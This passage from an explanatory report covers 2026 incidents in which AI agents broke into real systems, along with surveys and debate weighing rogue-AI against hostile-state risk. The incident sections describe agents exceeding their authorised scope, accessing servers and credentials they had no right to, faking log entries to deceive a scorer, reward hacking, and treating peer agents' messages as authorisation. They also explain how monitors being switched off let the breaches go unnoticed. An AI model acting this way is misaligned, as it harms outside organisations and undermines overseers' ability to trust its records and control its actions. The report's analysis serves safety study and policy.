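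The transcripts show, however, that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", which the transcripts do not support, though they are consistent with a remark it quoted from Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be manipulative. Only three to six agents considered telling a human, and none did.

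Agents also worked on falsifying their own records. At least 96 transcripts contain faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automatic scorer and only rarely about hiding from people. That is somewhat reassuring about their motives, but a technique that fools a scorer would also fool an engineer who reads the same transcript.

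Two thirds of the sampled agents sought infrastructure or credentials in general, often without a clear idea of how these would help. This resembles the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But some agents risked their own survival, the first item on Bostrom's list, by volunteering for experiments that were likely to wreck their runs. In one message, a volunteer was asked to confirm that it accepted "permadeath". Most of these volunteers had concluded that they could no longer pass, so they had little to gain by continuing. The theory less easily explains why they gave up their runs for agents with different tasks. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of its training of agents to work in teams.

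These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details from what they published. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. There was far too much text for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They did not check the table of motives in detail. Still, almost every agent sampled mentioned the scorer, and the messages and the timing of the attack fit that explanation.

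### A research task in Australia

A few weeks before the Hugging Face incident, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on health. Unlike the Hugging Face agents, it had not been told to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June. The agent had tried and failed to get unpublished data from a health statistics agency. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data.

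The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent would not accept the system's repeated refusals, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which relays a Reuters report. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the portal held only aggregate statistics and no one's medical history. OpenAI told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

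OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing old agent runs, and reported it a month later. It sent the report to an email address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, found the email there on 11 September, twelve weeks after the break-in. The prime minister's office learned of the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and that the company's response had not been good enough. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents had reached data on at least five Australian government websites, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was spending more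 than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents. One of the later Australian cases involved a research database at the New South Wales crime statistics office.

METR and Redwood published excerpts from the Hugging Face transcripts, but nobody has published the Medicare agent's reasoning. The available record suggests that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. It was looking for spending data, was refused it by one source, and took it from another. This is in one respect more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because a request to research medical spending doesn't suggest breaking into a computer. Developers can stop running hacking tests on networked machines, but looking things up is one of the main jobs people want agents to do.

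### Cases at other companies

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that after the Hugging Face attack the company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no such case on an Australian site.

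bzh.life reports that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It says this is considered the first time an AI had left a controlled test and entered real systems, which is doubtful because Anthropic's tests began a month earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute has also published a report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during its own cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues note that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards.

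The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants developers to log them and have independent researchers investigate the "motives" behind the worst. Most of the public record is what the companies chose to disclose. In Anthropic's and Google's cases, the published facts are consistent with agents trying to finish a test that someone had mistakenly connected to the real world, but too few details are public to rule out most other explanations.

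### The task, the test and the missing safeguards

Three causes recur in these cases: the agents were pursuing their assigned task, the people who set it up had made mistakes, and safeguards that protect ordinary customers were switched off or absent.

In each case, the agents were pursuing the task they had been given. OpenAI says its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and took more risks the longer they worked. Training had encouraged this behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process then rewarded some of that behaviour. Developers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high score in a way they did not intend. OpenAI did not want agents to attack other companies, but it had been giving higher scores to agents that looked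 for ways around obstacles.

The faulty test made this much worse. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents would have had little reason to look for help if the tasks had been solvable, or if there had been an approved way to report broken ones.

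OpenAI's usual safeguards might have prevented the breach. To measure what the models could do, the company had turned off the filters that block hacking requests. It also ran these tests without its usual monitors, which use AI to read agents' reasoning. It later found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some conditions.

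That reduction is large but may be less reassuring than it sounds. When agents can share what they find, the important number is the chance that at least one of them finds a way out. If the reduction applied evenly to the July attack, it would leave seven agents instead of 700, but a single agent found the credentials and the first route into Hugging Face's servers and posted them for the others.

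The Medicare agent also lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Kwon said in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests and gets an alarm if they use the internet in an unexpected way. He said this allowed OpenAI to warn New South Wales within 48 hours. OpenAI has made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models in training and tests that involve tools. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

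### Whether bad engineering explains it

A sceptic could explain these events without a rogue AI: OpenAI built persistent programs, told them to hack, gave them impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and ignored the alarms, and the programs optimised for their goals by whatever means worked. On this reading, calling them a "swarm" that wanted something makes a badly run laboratory sound like science fiction. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this reading, describing an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malicious intent.

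Most of this is right, and it counts heavily against the popular fear. These cases show no sign of an AI that condemned humanity. But the safety argument applies even to machines without malice or, in any deep sense, volition, such as Russell's coffee robot. Hugging Face lost control of its servers and credentials whether or not the agents meant any harm, and a similar attack that brought down a hospital's systems would do just as much damage if the agent was only pursuing a high test score.

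Poor engineering explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them carried on after writing that the attack was unauthorised. In its article on the technical report, CyberScoop says OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The description of the breach as "a rare combination of events" is also harder to accept now that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

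None of this amounted to loss of control in the strict sense. Once OpenAI's staff understood the alert of 19 July, they stopped the test runs within about a day. By 23 July they had reported shutting down the family of research models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. The agents had been out for far longer than that before anyone in charge realised. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says current models are capable enough for loss-of-control incidents to be possible.

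### When an accident looks like an attack

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It could tell from the speed and number of the attacker's actions that the attacker was an AI system. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over five days. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to decipher what the agents had tried to conceal. But it could not determine from this evidence whether the operator was a criminal, a government or an AI laboratory.

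The agents had left a confusing trail because they used other people's credentials and worked partly through a computer that a third company's customer was renting. The two companies worked out what had happened by sharing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked about them, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Rival governments would be much less likely to share such evidence.

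Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't told it. If the agency had spotted the intruder in June, it would have seen someone probing a government health system, getting past repeated refusals and placing a test file on the server. An investigator would reasonably have suspected a foreign state, particularly in a country whose allies attribute most serious attacks on infrastructure to states. In a crisis, a government might not wait twelve weeks for an email explaining the breach. An accident at one company could then add to the structural risk that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described.

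A government's own agents could cause the same confusion. No government has publicly reported that its agents exceeded their orders, so the evidence is indirect. But an intelligence service that uses agents for hacking would recreate much of what went wrong at OpenAI. It would want models without filters against hacking, give them difficult targets and tell them what not to touch. In the Hugging Face transcripts, agents recognised such a limit and crossed it. In the Chinese campaign of September 2025, people still approved the main steps. A service that removed those people to move faster would rely on the agents to respect the limits.

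Agents can also take orders from the wrong source. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face and wrote that it should not do real harm. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. If agents can accept authorisation from each other's messages, an enemy who found the channel used by a state's agents might be able to give them orders too.

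Hostile governments can also learn from the July attack. OpenAI expects attackers to refine groups of cooperating agents and use them deliberately, and calls this a credible near-term threat. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that others might do on purpose what his company's agents did by accident. The July agents would have been poorly suited to a secret operation, which needs agents that follow instructions. They overloaded a service, got in each other's way and triggered alerts. Progress on alignment would therefore make accidental attacks of this kind less likely, but would also make the method more useful to deliberate attackers.

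### Australia's new rules

On 10 November Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reported that the Australian government had accepted every recommendation, more than 15 in all, from an urgent review of the OpenAI case. AI companies will have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. The government will also consider changing the criminal law to cover serious misconduct, and will improve how agencies share information about AI incidents. In September, government sources thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken existing law, according to ABC reporting cited in The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

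A new regulator will check how companies develop and deploy AI systems, run independent evaluations and be able to impose penalties. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that evaluation will be compulsory for open models too. The government plans to introduce these measures in a bill in 2027, although in September a minister had hoped to introduce one before the end of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report.

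The official statement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control. The definition will matter because agents constantly break small rules, and serious cases would be hard to find if companies had to report every deleted test. The duty also covers only incidents a company has noticed, and OpenAI took almost two months to notice the Medicare breach. Prompt reporting of detected incidents would help with attribution as well as safety, since a government that learns within hours that an intruder was a company's stray agent has less reason to blame another state. Foreign intelligence services, however, will not report their own agents. The evaluation of open models is the measure in the package most relevant to hostile users, but testing a model in Australia does not stop anyone abroad from running it.

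## What surveys and forecasts published by late 2026 say about the two threats

The agent incidents of 2026 were real but small, and nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from them. The available estimates are instead opinions collected from AI researchers, forecasters and the public. Very few of the questions they were asked compare a rogue AI directly with a hostile government, and some that seem to be about one threat cover both.

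### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. In October 2023, 2,778 responded, about one in seven of those invited. AI Impacts asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 73% said substantial or extreme concern was warranted about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and the same share said so about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Only false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%) concerned more of them.

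AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but didn't publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that between 69% and 72% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups and authoritarian control, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

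That is a wide margin, but "concern" can mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be terrible, or both, and AI Impacts says it can't tell from the answers which was meant. Also, neither misuse scenario describes one country attacking another. A researcher who worries about a government watching its own citizens may have no view on whether that government would use AI against a foreign power grid.

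AI Impacts also asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| | October 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Results published | January 2024 | September 2026 |
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question in the later survey, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

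The question behind these numbers covers more than a rogue AI. A war of extinction fought with AI weapons under human control would count, and so, arguably, would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if nobody died. Yet the numbers are often taken to be the chance of a rogue AI. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, for example, described the 2023 result as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity.

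Another version of the 2023 question named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. Its median was 10%, compared with 5% for extinction from AI in general, even though extinction from one cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The two versions went to different people, but the most likely explanation is that a specific cause is easier to imagine. A difference between 5% and 10% on such questions may therefore reflect the wording more than the risk.

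Researchers answered the later survey well before the agent break-ins of 2026, and AI Impacts published their answers 21 months after they gave them. About 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied. AI Impacts thinks researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it used to build its invitation list.

In December 2024, 34% of the researchers preferred a faster pace of AI development over the next five years and 34% preferred a slower one. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of respondents to a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The events of the summer may well have changed some minds, but the surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is unclear.

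A more structured survey also put human use of AI near the top. Two research groups at MIT questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports each expert's three biggest concerns, out of 24 risks, for the period to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%. AI pursuing its own goals, a separate item, was not in the top five. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the leading concern was far from a consensus.

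IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the study's most alarming result: the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these percentages can't be compared with estimates of extinction risk.

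### Forecasters and experts on extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring people's estimates closer together. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting in 2022 by 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

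Experts and superforecasters did not converge on the risk of human extinction from AI in a forecasting tournament that closed on 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later checked 38 short-term questions from the tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For three tests of language models, the experts had put the probability of the scores that models reached at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The superforecasters had put it at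 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

This is a reason to think the 0.38% is too low, at least for superforecasters who reached it by assuming that AI would improve slowly. It is weaker support for the experts' 3%, because someone can correctly predict how fast models will improve at mathematics and still be wrong about whether such models would kill everyone.

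### What the American public fears more

Polls of the public have come closer than the expert surveys to asking which threat is greater. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most worried AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others.

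The order is striking because rogue agents had been in the news for two months. But "humans" includes criminals, companies, and both the respondents' own government and foreign ones. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so some of the 52% may have been thinking of those companies rather than the Chinese government. The same poll found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so most people who are more afraid of misuse evidently haven't dismissed the threat from AI itself.

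Another poll asked about foreign governments but included no other threat to compare them with. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded. The question did not specify how serious the attack would be, so on a loose reading it would cover the state hacking that companies have already recorded.

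In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% of respondents saw a high risk of human extinction and 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The hacking question covers both the July attack on Hugging Face and an attack ordered by a foreign intelligence service, so the answers don't show which people had in mind.

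Polls on the contest with China are more useful because some of them make people choose. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which 80% favoured careful development to manage risks and 20% preferred to move fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten adults called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said this about competing with China.

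CBS, however, found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. These results are compatible, because people can want to be ahead of China without wanting to take extra risks to get there. When Fox asked people to choose, few accepted the argument for racing that had become common in Washington.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

In 2025 Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied how AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it by examining three possible methods of extinction.

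Nuclear weapons did not look sufficient to cause human extinction. Even an AI that controlled all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads couldn't kill everyone directly. The fires would put less soot into the air than the asteroid impact that probably wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Billions of people might die, but some would probably survive.

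An engineered pathogen was harder to dismiss as a cause of extinction. A disease that reached everyone and killed 99.99% of them would still leave about 820,000 of 8.2 billion people alive, and isolated communities might never catch it. To kill everyone, an AI would need several pathogens or some way to kill the survivors, and RAND could not rule this out. According to RAND's report, as quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen might not have to be more than 99% lethal if an attacker combined it with other methods.

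Vermeer's team thought people could survive ordinary warming by moving towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries or longer. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to get factories to produce that amount without governments noticing and stopping it. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* says nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics are a bigger threat.

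For any of these plans to work, an AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep operating after human society had collapsed.

RAND concluded that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome", and that such an actor would still face major obstacles. The team found routes to extinction that it couldn't exclude, so its starting hypothesis did not fully hold, but it did not estimate how likely any of those routes were.

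The study especially undermines the idea of an AI that removes people for the planet's sake. Two of RAND's three methods, nuclear war and a lethal greenhouse effect, would destroy much of the living world along with humanity, so only a pathogen specific to humans would suit such an AI. Governments have an obvious reason not to seek extinction, because their own leaders would die too. If extinction requires intent, a hostile state is therefore unlikely to cause it, and a small group that wants everyone dead is a more likely source.

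Researchers who fear the instrumental route can object that RAND considered only methods people already understand. A far more capable system might find others, or might kill people slowly by taking over land, water and energy, even if their deaths were not its goal. The study also leaves out permanent disempowerment, in which an AI permanently takes decisions away from humans, which it could do without releasing a pathogen. The AI Impacts question includes this outcome.

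### How strong the evidence is for each threat

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence for each threat in words, not on a common numerical scale. On misuse, it found that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI in cyber operations, though it was uncertain whether AI would help attackers more than defenders. Influence operations using AI were documented but not widespread. The report's findings on biological weapons were less definite. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices, but it was hard to tell how much the practical difficulties of making a weapon still held people back.

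They judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. They noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. They also warned that models increasingly recognised tests, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss.

The report came out in February 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not include that attack's evidence of agents ignoring limits on real networks. The attack did not overturn the report's judgement about capability, because people could still shut the agents down.

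### An illustration of expected harm

Expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do, is one way to compare a likely but limited harm with an unlikely but total one. The following figures are invented, except for the world population of 8.2 billion, and measure harm only in deaths.

If there is a 50% chance that a hostile state will use AI in an attack that kills a million people, the expected harm is 500,000 deaths. An AI that kills everyone would cause 8.2 billion deaths, so the expected harm is greater only if the chance of that happening is above about 0.006% (500,000 divided by 8.2 billion).

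| Deaths caused by the hostile state | Probability | Expected deaths | Probability of extinction at which the ranking flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50% | 500,000 | 0.006% (1 in 16,400) |
| 100 million | 10% | 10 million | 0.12% (1 in 820) |
| 1 billion | 10% | 100 million | 1.2% (1 in 82) |

In the first two rows, extinction ranks first with either the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3%. In the third, extinction ranks first only with the experts' figure, and the hostile state ranks first with the superforecasters'.

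This method gives extinction heavy weight, because multiplying almost any probability by 8.2 billion produces a large number. Counting the people who would otherwise have been born would increase that weight further. But the table gives no weight to freedom, so a hostile state that imposed a permanent dictatorship without killing anyone would score zero.

The calculation also treats the threats as separate, and they probably aren't. In the first row, for example, the attack might lead other countries to rush to use AI systems they can barely control. If the chance of extinction from a rogue AI were then 3% with the attack and 1% without it, the overall chance of extinction would be 2%, because the attack has a 50% chance of happening.

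The chance that both happen is 50% of 3%, or 1.5%, because the attack makes extinction more likely. Multiplying the two separate probabilities, 50% and 2%, gives only 1%. This error matters more when someone decides what to prevent. Counted separately, the attack accounts for 500,000 expected deaths, but preventing it would also lower the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, which avoids another 82 million expected deaths. That makes the hostile state more than 160 times as important as it looked, even though the rogue AI would cause most of the harm.

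The dependence can also run the other way. An accident would raise the chance of war if a government mistook a company's stray AI agents for a foreign attack.

### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist. He argues that asking such questions promotes the idea they are supposed to test.

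If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the people who answered would be more worried than researchers in general. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that AI Impacts checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the check could only compare characteristics AI Impacts already knew, which did not include the beliefs of the people who declined.

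Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, an audience at Harvard that had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Before the event began, the audience's mean answer to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean.

Wording can have an even larger effect. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, though the two outcomes sound nearly the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the limits of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already heard.

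Even with better surveys, nobody could check forecasts of human extinction the way they can check weather forecasts, by counting how many of a hundred days with a predicted 30% chance of rain were wet. A figure of 10% looks precise but may express little more than unease, and people with similar knowledge give very different figures. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at roughly half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

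Grace's reply, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, is that a general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the precise percentage. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes all produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. Grace and her co-authors also concede that experts' predictions aren't a reliable guide to the truth.

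A government that gives no estimate of the two risks still judges them when it sets its budget. If it spends heavily on defence against foreign hackers and almost nothing on controlling AI systems, it has in effect decided that loss of control is improbable. Stating a figure would let other people challenge that judgement.

Grace's reply supports the modest claim that many AI researchers don't consider the risk negligible. It doesn't justify treating 10% as a measurement or concluding that the danger doubled between the two surveys. It also doesn't settle which threat is greater, since the main extinction question covers both. The numbers are most useful when a decision depends only on whether a risk exceeds some threshold. If a hostile state might kill a million people, it is enough to judge whether extinction is likelier than about one in 16,400. If it might kill a billion, the threshold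 lies between the superforecasters' estimate and the experts', and nobody has a good way to tell which group is right.

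## The public dispute over which threat comes first, September to December 2026

Nobody can say precisely how likely either catastrophe is, but governments and companies still have to decide which to guard against first. From September 2026 they argued about it in public. Researchers at AI companies warned that their employers could lose control of the systems they were building, and the Trump administration replied that letting China get ahead was the greater danger. A few writers on the left objected that both sides were overlooking how governments, including the American one, were already using AI that worked as intended.

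### Warnings from inside the companies

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* quotes him as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, endorsed this and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

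Hubinger also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That claim is better evidence than the estimate, which nobody can check. He researches AI safety, so he is well placed to know whether such a plan exists.

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds one first, because none could control it. This argument applies even if the AI doesn't side with the planet. The summer's break-ins by AI agents support part of it, since the agents recognised limits and crossed them. But people stopped those agents, and stealing a credential is far less serious than causing human extinction.

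Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. *Is AI About to Destroy Humanity?* (Feffer, 2026), a column for Foreign Policy In Focus, divides the essay's proposal into three parts. Outside monitors would assess the risks of AI models, democracies would agree on safety standards, and global coordination would then bring in authoritarian governments. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal, and NDTV reports that the heads of Microsoft and Google's AI division did too. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

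The order of the three parts partly answers the objection that China won't stop, because only the last part needs a rival's consent. A company can admit monitors regardless of what Beijing does, and democracies can agree on standards among themselves. However, monitors alone don't slow development, because a company can read their findings and carry on. Common standards could slow it, but that would reduce the American lead. Feffer thought the plan sensible but possibly too late, since companies profit from the race and already use AI to train AI.

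Some people moved towards this view during the autumn. Alexandr Wang, who once championed the race with China and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on 22 November. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted the essay and went further, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

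### The case for staying first

President Trump rejected the warnings. Feffer quotes him calling efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Neither remark is about whether people can control a superintelligence, and a president's intelligence would help little against a system that nobody knows how to switch off. By November his tone was milder. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it".

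Jay Clayton, who succeeded Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence, made a more serious case for being first in AI. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). He argued that falling behind would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would better position the United States to deal with them. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that on CNBC in September he had rejected pausing AI development because other countries were continuing theirs, and had said no American should think a pause was a good strategy.

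In this version of the argument, even if AI could become uncontrollable, the country with the best models has the best chance of understanding and containing whatever goes wrong. This has some merit because researchers can't study the failures of a system they don't have, but the leading country is also the first to be exposed to those failures.

In a second CNBC interview, in October, Clayton said the United States was competing with Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that he credited those three with significant technical capabilities in AI and said, "We need to stay ahead of them." They have skilled hackers, but staying ahead of them in AI is not hard, and in March Gabbard had named only China as a competitor. Clayton's warning that anyone can use an open-source model for harm once it is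 released applies much better to these three. A faster American programme would not prevent that, and it would make the problem worse if American companies published the results.

He also cited a spying case in which the FBI had charged an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, with hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed unreleased research. Clayton called the case evidence of how far people will go to take America's lead, but he did not say that a government was behind it. The case is a good reason to guard AI companies, but it provides little evidence about the threat from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

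Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named a different threat, "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he calls American laboratories' technological lead the best defence against them. A better model can help defenders find flaws first, but an American lead also gives rivals better models to rent or steal unless the companies can keep those rivals out. In the best-known Chinese campaign, in September 2025, the attackers used Claude, an American model.

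### Frankenstein and regulatory capture

Vice President Vance questioned why AI companies were asking for rules, saying on 14 September that their requests felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026). He accepted that AI carried risks and wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules, but he also wanted the United States to stay ahead in what he called a long-term race with China.

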